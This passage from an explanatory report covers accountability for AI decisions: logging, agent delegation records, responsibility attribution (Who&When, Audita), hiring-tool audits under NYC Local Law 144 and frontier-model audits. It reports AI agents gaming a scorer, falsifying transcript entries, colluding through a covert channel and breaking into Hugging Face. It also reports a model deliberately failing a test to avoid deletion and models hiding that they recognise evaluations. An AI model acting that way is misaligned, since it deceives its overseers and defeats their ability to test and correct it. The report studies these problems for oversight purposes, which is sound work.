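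Article 19, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26(6), with the same six-month minimum (appliedAI Institute, *Record-keeping*). For hiring tools, all these duties start in December 2027.

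Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. CK, the Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract, spent years trying to find out why. A parent who is turned down for a job may suspect discrimination only after meeting other rejected parents a year later. By then the employer may have deleted the logs, and might argue that data protection law required it to.

The company with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a job applicant to an explanation from the employer, but the AI vendor has the model version, the training data and the test results. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not give the applicant a right to see either company's logs, and the applicant has no contract with the vendor.

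The employer could largely solve this before buying the tool by requiring the vendor to archive every version, rerun contested decisions on request, and hand over the results. An employer that asks only after a complaint has much less bargaining power. It also has a weak excuse for not knowing why the applicant failed, since it could have asked earlier.

### Identifying an agent and the person behind it

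Records are harder to interpret when AI agents can pass work to one another. A hiring manager's agent might ask a second agent to collect applications, and the second might send them to the vendor's tool. A log that attributes the rejection to "agent 2" is of little use if nobody knows whose agent that was.

*Visibility into AI agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses giving agents identifiers, logging their activity and monitoring them in real time. An identifier, like a car's number plate, lets someone who encounters an agent trace it to a person or company. An activity log records what the agent did.

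Neither shows what the agent had permission to do. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated delegation and authorized AI agents*, therefore proposed verifiable records of delegation, building on the systems people already use to log in to websites. The manager could make such a record by digitally signing a statement with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The statement might allow the agent to rank applicants for one post until the end of June, but not to reject anybody. If the agent rejected someone anyway, the record would show that it had exceeded its authority. The record would also show if the manager had allowed rejections.

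A signature proves only that someone used a particular key, so it is weak evidence of who acted when colleagues share a login. Permissions can also be very broad, like the rules that many Claude Code users wrote, and signing such a rule would not show that the user had thought about any particular action.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 records of groups of AI agents failing at tasks. The test is to identify from each record the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best of the original methods, which used language models as judges, named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent.

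Du and Chen repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. The judge that best identified the agent at fault read the record step by step and was right 51.1 per cent of the time. The best result for identifying the step where the error occurred was 33.7 per cent, from a judge that repeatedly halved the record to narrow down the error. An investigator who relied on judges like these would accuse the wrong agent about half the time, though newer models may well do better.

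The benchmark also assumes that each failure has one culprit. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the records, an agent whose role included checking or directing the others stayed silent during the decisive error, and the benchmark did not count it as responsible. In the hiring case, this would be like blaming the vendor's tool without asking what the recruiter was supposed to do.

### Audita and degrees of responsibility

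Du and Chen designed Audita to handle failures with several causes. They intended it for factories and warehouses where AI systems direct groups of robots, but it also works for software agents.

Every message between agents, robots and human supervisors records its sender, its content, the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect, and the sender signs it. At regular intervals the system computes a short code from all the messages so far, and the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator each keep a copy. If anyone later alters a message, the recomputed code will no longer match the saved copies, so the others will notice.

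After an accident, the operator defines the harm, for example that a robot came too close to a worker. Audita traces the messages that led to it and discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, sometimes while holding certain other messages fixed. A failure to act, such as a supervisor not ordering a halt, can count as a cause as well. Every member of the set gets a degree of responsibility:

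degree = 1 ÷ (number of messages changed + number held fixed)

If two robots each received a command that was enough to cause the accident, preventing it would have required changing both commands, so each command has a degree of responsibility of ½. In the hiring case, changing any one of the score, the cut-off or the recruiter's approval would have prevented the rejection, so each has a degree of 1.

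These degrees add up to 3 because, as Du and Chen state, they are not shares of the blame. A jury dividing 100 per cent of the fault between a driver and a carmaker could not take the percentages from Audita's results.

Next, Audita reruns the events without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount. Finally, it checks each party's conduct against a list of duties registered in advance. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. Audita can therefore find that a supervisor broke a rule but did not help to cause the harm, or that a robot caused an injury while following every rule.

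Du and Chen tested the method on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. They introduced some errors deliberately, and 145 of the attempts they analysed failed. In 138 of these, a model that made a mistake shared responsibility with the model that was supposed to combine the answers properly. They measured how far the degrees of responsibility assigned by each method were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect score. A language model used as a judge scored 0.589, and a version of Audita that was not given the right answers to the problems scored 0.159.

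Du and Chen also simulated more than 1,000 robot incidents, using 42 public accident records as a guide, and Audita's results were exactly right. In 300 further accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita blamed no one. The language models blamed someone every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none". When they forged messages in an unsigned copy of the record, an innocent party was blamed in all 450 trials, while the signed record gave the same result as before.

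The perfect score shows only that Audita applies its definition of responsibility accurately, because the correct answers came from the same definition. The tests do not settle whether a court should accept that definition, and they involved no real robots or accidents. Audita also depends on rerunning the system exactly and on the agents communicating through the recorded channel. A reduced version, tested on the Who&When records without reruns or signed messages, named the right agent only 40.8 per cent of the time.

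One of the attacks that Du and Chen tried resembles a moral crumple zone. A dishonest participant arranges events so that only an innocent party can still prevent the harm. That party is then a cause of the harm, and Audita gives it a degree of 1, but because it breached no duty, Audita does not find it culpable. Uber's decision to disable automatic braking put its safety driver in a similar position, though the company did not intend to frame her. Unlike the innocent party, however, she had a duty to watch the road.

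### What the records of the Hugging Face break-in showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator, and the research group Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

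The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found a way to leave messages. OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 of these messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their chains of thought. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

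The investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators also traced some of the instructions to one agent that did much of the organising. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to it.

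The records also help explain why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents tasks they could not complete within the rules, and they began looking for ways to cheat. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, but here the agents' messages and actions both supported this explanation, which makes it fairly convincing.

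Agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them apparently small experiments. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had deleted or rewritten transcripts afterwards, but could not rule it out. A signed and sealed record like Audita's would expose later changes, but it could not stop an agent from making false entries.

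Audita would have been hard to apply to this incident for other reasons. The agents used a channel that nobody had intended for communication, and some of them shared files elsewhere. The investigators also could not rerun events with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the period that the investigators could examine, which ended on 13 July, before agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not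 to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation* argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can edit it. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice for more data when the initial material proved inadequate. Both points are fair, since the investigators learned far more than outsiders could have from a press release, but only because OpenAI allowed it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

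The investigators also had too much data to read themselves, so they had to leave much of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, the AI's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

*How good are slop-vestigators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, tested how well AI models can reconstruct who did what from logs. The researchers gave twelve models the logs of another group of OpenAI agents, which had been leaving messages on a German wiki, and compared the models' reports with one by human investigators. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5 per cent on a score that mainly measured how many of the human investigators' findings its reports covered. Another AI model did most of the marking, so the exact figure is uncertain.

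OpenAI's models were much less likely than the others to trace the agents to an AI company. Loyalty to OpenAI does not seem to explain this, because these models did no better overall when the researchers changed the names in the logs to make Anthropic look responsible. An investigator's choice of model can therefore affect whether the report names a company.

### From a sequence of events to a responsible person

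Wijk and colleagues had the most success in reconstructing the sequence of events, but establishing causes was harder. They argue that the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. This is plausible, but confirming it would require running the agents again with tasks they could complete.

More detailed logs would not settle who was responsible. On 4 July, before the break-in, the agents' activity caused an outage. A security investigation followed, and OpenAI paused some of its tests and replaced the affected system. On 7 July it approved a restart. Whether the people who approved this were at fault depends on what they should have checked first, such as whether the agents could still communicate. The answer has to come from the law, company policy or a standard of reasonable care, and it may matter in the lawsuit California has since brought against OpenAI.

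When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties in their simulated incidents and kept the facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

Suppose the log shows that a recruiter approved an applicant's rejection after 30 seconds without opening the file. If the employer had told recruiters to read each file and given them ten minutes to do it, the recruiter neglected a duty. If it had told them to clear two hundred files an hour, the employer is more to blame. An employer could write the recruiters' duties into the logging system, as Audita requires, but it would then be setting the standard for judging its own conduct. It might register a duty to read every file and leave out the hourly target.

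Some records name a person. A manager who signs an instruction to reject everyone scoring below 60, or who lets an agent turn applicants down without asking for approval, can fairly be asked to justify that choice. Establishing who made the choice is usually easier than establishing who caused an outcome, because nobody has to rerun a model or interpret thousands of messages. Without such a record, the manager could deny having made the choice, though some critics argue that traceability can even weaken accountability.

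The record of the recruiter's approval also identifies them, and an employer looking for someone to blame could misuse it. A good log would protect the recruiter by recording the click along with the length of the queue, the time available and the fact that the screen showed only a score. But the employer decides which of these the system records.

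## Technical audits of AI systems

An employer that chooses what its hiring system logs can leave out anything embarrassing. Auditors depend less on those logs because they can test the screening tool on new cases. For example, an auditor could give the tool a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in a career break, and detect a penalty for the break before it harmed any real applicant.

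An audit's result can depend on which criteria are chosen. If the vendor and the auditor agree to test only for bias by sex and race, even a careful auditor could pass a tool that penalises career breaks.

### From scope to consequence

An auditor first has to decide whether to examine the vendor's tool alone or the employer's whole procedure, including the cut-off of 60 and the recruiters who confirm rejections. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York City's law on hiring tools requires audits but leaves this choice open. The tool might score men and women alike while recruiters override low scores mostly for men, and an audit of the tool alone would miss that.

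The auditor then needs criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a proposal from practising auditors, draws on financial auditing. Its criteria for New York's law cover selection rates and how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks, because statistics alone can miss the effects of bias. The governance questions are the most useful for attributing responsibility, since answering them usually requires identifying who is in charge of the tool.

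The tests an auditor can run depend largely on what the client lets them see. An auditor with only a login can submit applications and compare the scores, while one who also has the training data can look for the source of a penalty in those scores. The auditor then writes a report, often after the client has had a chance to correct factual errors, and the contract may let the client decide who reads it. Acting on the findings is up to the vendor, which might retrain the tool, or the employer, which might stop using it. New York's law only requires the employer to publish a summary of the results and doesn't require either of these steps, however bad the results are.

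### Who does the audit, and what they can see

In an internal audit, the vendor's own staff test the tool. They know the product, have access to the code, and can fix faults before release. But companies rarely share the results, and outsiders do not find such audits credible, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), which draws on work by Deborah Raji and others. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the EU will nevertheless let providers of hiring tools check their own compliance without an outside body.

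In a commissioned audit, the client chooses and pays an outside firm. New York's law requires this kind of audit but calls the auditor independent, meaning the auditor has no financial stake in the client or the outcome.

Researchers, journalists and regulators can also audit a system and publish their findings without the company's permission, but they often have to work from public records or the system's outputs. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend, and reported that it was racially biased.

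In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four kinds of access, which would reveal different things about the screening tool:

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it could reveal about the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | That a career break lowers the score |
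| Grey-box | Some of the workings, such as a chain of thought | Whether the tool's written reasoning mentions the break |
| White-box | The model's weights, structure and internal activity | How the tool calculates the penalty |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and company documents | Where the penalty came from, and who knew about it |

To determine which people were responsible for the rejection, an auditor needs documents and interviews with staff more than a closer look at the model. Even reading every weight in the model would not show whether a manager had seen a warning about career breaks.

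### New York's test for bias

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

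The main statistic is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). If the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. A ratio of 0.6 is below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

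Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the proportions of each group that score above the median for all applicants, although the employer may use a different cut-off. For example, if 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio is 0.92. The published ratio is still 0.92 even if only 10 of those women and 20 of those men reach the employer's cut-off, so that women pass at half the rate of men.

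### What the ratio leaves open

Even an accurate ratio does not show how many people the tool treated unfairly. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply and that the groups are otherwise comparable, so the tool would have selected 50 of the women if they had been men. It actually selected 30. It is tempting to conclude that being a woman cost 20 applicants their chance, but the same rates also fit a very different situation:

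| What the tool would do with the 100 women | If it never favours anyone for being a woman | At the opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Select them either way | 30 | 0 |
| Select them only as women | 0 | 30 |
| Select them only as men | 20 | 50 |
| Reject them either way | 50 | 20 |

In both columns, the tool selects 30 women and would have selected 50 if they had been men. So of the 70 women it rejected, somewhere between 20 and 50 would have got through as men, which is between 29 and 71 per cent. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published general formulas for such limits in 2000. Here they come to

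lower limit = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ women's rejection rate = (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29

upper limit = men's rate ÷ women's rejection rate = 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71

The opposite extreme is far-fetched, since it requires that the tool would have rejected every woman it selected if she had been a man, so the true figure is probably closer to 29 per cent. But a claimant in a civil case usually has to show that something is more likely than not, and this range extends from below 50 per cent to above it. It is also impossible to tell from the rates which women were affected. If the groups are not comparable, for example because the men have more relevant experience, the limits do not apply.

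It seems easier to change the recorded sex in one woman's file to male and run the file through the tool again. If her score rises from 52 to 64, the tool scored her lower because of her recorded sex, and that difference is why she didn't get the interview. An auditor needs only black-box access for this, as long as the vendor has kept the version of the tool that scored her.

If the score stays the same, the rerun shows much less. The simplified tool in the earlier examples uses only years of experience and months out of work, so changing the recorded sex cannot change its score. The tool could still reject women more often than men if women take longer breaks to care for children. The rerun also leaves the applicant's career break in the file, although she might never have taken it if she had been a man. It does not show whether the recruiter would have looked more closely at a man's application.

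*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes this kind of counterfactual audit for individual decisions. The auditor uses sensitive characteristics such as sex only for the audit, never for scoring, and sends suspicious decisions to a person for review because a false alarm could harm a candidate. The results are "evidence for a person, not a verdict", which seems the right way to treat a rerun whatever its outcome.

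### How the New York law worked in practice

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and candidate notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

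The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for a tool that another can use without one. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said the law did not apply to them. The employer in the hiring case could try to avoid the law by declaring that its recruiters give the score and the application equal weight, even if they approve nearly every rejection.

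An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues found audits containing 386 ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers holding back bad results would explain the difference, but Wright and colleagues cannot prove that this happened.

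Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 per cent of these, at least one ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this contradicts the earlier finding less sharply than it seems to.

They also found that it was often impossible to tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so in theory an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Auditors may use artificial test data if there is not enough real data, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which could hardly detect bias in the actual tool.

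Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. If all 25 are women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate is 40 ÷ 125 = 32 per cent and the ratio falls to 0.64. If they are all women it selected, the ratio rises to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The proportion fell to 28 per cent on the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing information resembled the others.

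City officials did little to find these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcing the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Of the test calls the staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the department responsible.

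The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). An applicant who gets a form letter may not know that a tool scored them, or that an audit of the tool should be on the employer's website. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

### Audits of the most capable models

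Auditing *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose models, is a larger task because auditors have to consider harms as different as cyberattacks and theft of the model itself, and because the developer may change the system within days of the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence they can place in an audit's conclusions.

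A level 1 audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but mostly has to trust what the company says about its practices. At level 2, the auditor spends months reading internal records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues expect this to uncover negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, though not sophisticated fraud. At level 3, the auditor stays for years and may examine anything. Level 4 would be continuous verification that could detect a company trying to deceive its auditors.

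In January 2026 they considered level 1 the peak of current practice, and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as the next step for the leading ones. The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters a lot for attributing responsibility. A level 1 report might establish that a model can help with a cyberattack, but it would take something like level 2 to show that the company skipped a safety check before releasing the model.

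Many of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from more auditing, but they are critical of current practice in their own profession. They report that test periods rarely last more than a few weeks, that companies sometimes change the model during testing, and that evaluators who want access to the next model may hesitate to publish damaging findings about the current one.

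Evaluators can see more if they work inside the company. In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers admit *embedded evaluators* with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and includes them among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of AI development. Someone who works at the company every day could notice that staff routinely skip a step in the safety policy, which an outside evaluator with only a login would miss. But embedded evaluators know that the company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

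Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three over safety concerns or for speaking out.

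These accounts do not show who was right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an auditor needs employees who can answer questions without first working out whether they might lose their job for answering. If a contract or a law specified in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, both sides would know when someone had broken the rules.

### When a model suspects a test

Even when an auditor has good access, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

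There is evidence that models sometimes adapt their behaviour to what they think will happen to them, although a model that thinks it may be undergoing a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from a policy institute, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Auditors cannot count on a model to reveal its suspicions. In tests, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

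A clean audit result is weaker evidence if the model can detect tests. If a model has 1,000 independent opportunities to misbehave and never does, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time in similar situations. But if the model identifies 960 of those cases as possible tests and always behaves well in such cases, only the other 40 are informative. The auditor can then conclude, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 7 per cent. Those 40 cases may also be unusual in some way that kept the model from identifying them as tests.

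The worst case for an auditor is a model that suspects it is being tested but does not say so. The model may behave just as well when it suspects nothing, but the auditor cannot tell from the test results alone. The auditor can check records of real use, since users are not testing the model, and white-box access might help detect suspicion that the model does not express. The problem cannot arise with the vendor's simple scoring formula, but an employer that screens applicants with a large language model could face a version of it if the model recognised the auditor's artificial CVs.

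A company that knew its model had identified nearly all of its test scenarios as likely tests could not reasonably claim afterwards that good behaviour in them was strong evidence that the model was safe.

### Who pays the auditor, and who can sue

An auditor whose clients can go elsewhere has a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor of hiring tools stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, but they could not find a published audit in which it had failed a tool on any of them. Clients may have withheld audits that reported failures, or there may not have been any.

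The best evidence that it matters who pays auditors comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite research that found that both companies and their auditors reported false data. In one of these studies, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more accurately, and the factories reduced their pollution.

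A similar system could work for AI. Brundage and colleagues discuss having auditors paid by insurers, by a fund that a regulator manages, or through a levy on the industry, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one. They do recommend borrowing some independence rules from other kinds of auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties with clients and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

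Critics also complain that nobody has agreed on what an auditor should check. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that laws requiring an "audit" of an AI system often leave the term vague. A precise definition does not fully solve this. Under Local Law 144, auditors calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio above 1. The auditors had different interpretations of which groups to include in the comparison.

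Financial auditors have detailed standards and regulators to enforce them. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable body for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. This seems more promising than asking city officials to recheck every report, given how many problems they missed in New York. Developing standards as settled as those for company accounts would still take years, and AI systems may change faster than the standards.

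The threat of a lawsuit also gives financial auditors a reason to be careful, but it does not protect everyone who relies on their work. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the accounts when buying its shares. US law allows some investors to sue an auditor over errors in the accounts a company files when it offers shares to the public. The rejected applicant is further removed from the auditor than either kind of investor, having neither read the report nor dealt with the firm that wrote it. Unless a legislature gives applicants a right to sue, the auditor will probably be liable only to the client.

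Auditors who faced claims from every applicant might narrow their audits until the reports meant very little. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established practice, while avoiding a gap in liability. If the protection also covered careless auditors, they would lose much of their reason to be thorough.

### What an audit can prove about fault

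Employers will cite a clean audit when an applicant sues. From October 2027, a Connecticut law, SB5, will prevent employers from using their reliance on an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim. But courts may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, as the Washington Legal Foundation explains. This is a reasonable compromise, because an employer that tested for bias has taken more care than one that did not.

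The weight of an audit as evidence depends on what the auditor tested. If the vendor has updated the tool since the audit, or the data came from other employers, a clean report does little to show that this employer was careful. A report on sex and race is relevant to a complaint about career breaks only if the complaint is that the penalty falls mainly on women. A court that accepted any audit certificate as proof of reasonable care would encourage employers to buy the cheapest one.

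Audits can also count against those who commission them. Suppose an auditor told the vendor in March that its tool penalised career breaks, the vendor passed the warning on to the employer in April, and the tool rejected the applicant in June. Both companies knew about the fault and could be asked why they carried on. If nobody had commissioned an audit but a routine test would have exposed the penalty, a court could still find that the vendor should have known. Either finding would support a claim of negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, and would weaken the vendor's excuse that nobody had written a rule about career breaks.

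This gives companies a reason not to test their tools, because a company that never tests will have no damaging report in its files. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance and describe similar behaviour in environmental policy and public health. Courts can weaken the incentive by treating a failure to test as evidence of negligence in itself, at least when the risk is well known and the test is cheap. Testing how a hiring tool treats career breaks would meet both conditions.

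However, proving that the vendor was negligent does not establish that its negligence is why a particular person was denied an interview. The simplified tool deducts 12 points for a 24-month break. An applicant with such a break who scored 40 would have scored 52 without the deduction and still fallen short of the cut-off. The applicant in the hiring case scored 52 and would have passed with 64. The audit report would be identical for both, so the applicant would still need someone to rerun their own file without the deduction.

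## Arguments that the three tools cannot close the gap, and the replies

Suppose the employer fixes most of what went wrong in the hiring case. Recruiters get time to read each file, applicants get an honest explanation, the system logs every step, and a competent auditor tests the tool every year. Some critics think that even then, there might be nobody who can answer for a mistaken rejection. They object to the three tools in principle, so if they are right, improving the tools will not help.

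### Better records and nobody to answer

*Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026) also opens with a rejected job applicant, and again everyone involved points to someone or something else. Heilbrunn distinguishes *auditability* from *accountability*. A decision is auditable if someone can reconstruct how it was made and check that everyone followed the rules. It is accountable only if someone exercised judgement in making it, can justify it, and will answer for its consequences. He thinks organisations' decisions are becoming more auditable but less accountable.

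Heilbrunn's explanation draws on Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt. Anders wrote that people can now produce things whose consequences they cannot grasp. Heilbrunn sees this in a bank where the loan officer cannot explain a credit score, the data scientists understand the model but not each prediction, and the executives who approved it do not know how it works. Arendt described how people in a bureaucracy can stop judging what they do. Heilbrunn argues that as understanding declines, organisations rely more on procedure, and staff ask whether they followed it instead of whether the decision was right. He imagines a manager who labels an employee as underperforming based on a dashboard, and who cites the dashboard when challenged.

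The essay is an unrefereed discussion paper without data. Even if both trends are real, better records may not be weakening accountability. A company that adopts a complicated tool will probably keep more records and spread each decision over more people. To show that the records do damage, someone would have to compare organisations that use similar tools but document them differently. The cases in earlier sections suggest that records mostly help. CK, the Austrian customer, had a case because the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her did not match the assessment it had sent to the phone company. Deleting an employer's logs would not help its recruiters understand the screening tool.

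Records can do harm if someone offers them in place of an answer. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* describes a wrong in which people obscure their responsibility by having a technology or process act for them, and let this keep others from demanding an account. A hiring manager might reply to the applicant's complaint with a complete log and a clean audit certificate. Both could be accurate, and the applicant might give up even though nobody had defended the penalty for career breaks.

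Heilbrunn wants organisations to keep identifiable people who can exercise judgement, and to expect managers to question a system's recommendations and justify departing from them. Asking for reasons only when a recruiter disagrees with the tool could backfire, because it gives the recruiter an incentive to agree. The employer should therefore also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where the recruiter agreed. Heilbrunn accepts that organisations need auditability as well as accountability, so his essay supports a more modest conclusion than its slogan: a record of a decision does not justify the decision, and an employer that keeps good records still has to appoint someone with the authority to defend or reverse a rejection.

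### A decision whose reasons the recruiter cannot see

Elden, writing on the preconditions of imputability, claims that responsibility cannot arise when an organisation formally assigns someone a decision whose operative reasons they cannot access or contest. Operative reasons are those that produced the decision, and they may differ from the reasons given in a rejection letter.

This seems to describe the recruiter exactly. The screen showed a score of 52 but not the reason behind the rejection, a 12-point deduction for a career break. The recruiter could not weigh a reason they didn't know about, and had nobody at the vendor to dispute it with. The argument goes further than a complaint about moral crumple zones, where someone takes more blame than they deserve. If Elden is right, the recruiter was never answerable for the rejection, whatever the log records. An audit that uncovers the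 deduction in the autumn cannot change that, because the recruiter did not know about it when approving the rejection in the spring.

Taken literally, the claim would excuse too many people. A doctor who prescribes a drug after a blood test may know nothing about the chemistry of the test, but is still responsible for the prescription. The doctor does know how often the test is wrong and what can distort it. Access to the reasons should therefore mean knowing enough to judge whether to rely on the result. For the recruiter, a warning that the tool marks people down for career breaks might be enough, even if no engineer could explain how the model calculates the penalty.

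The recruiter also decided to approve the rejection without opening the file, and knew why. They can answer for that smaller decision, even if a good answer would point directly to whoever set the pace.

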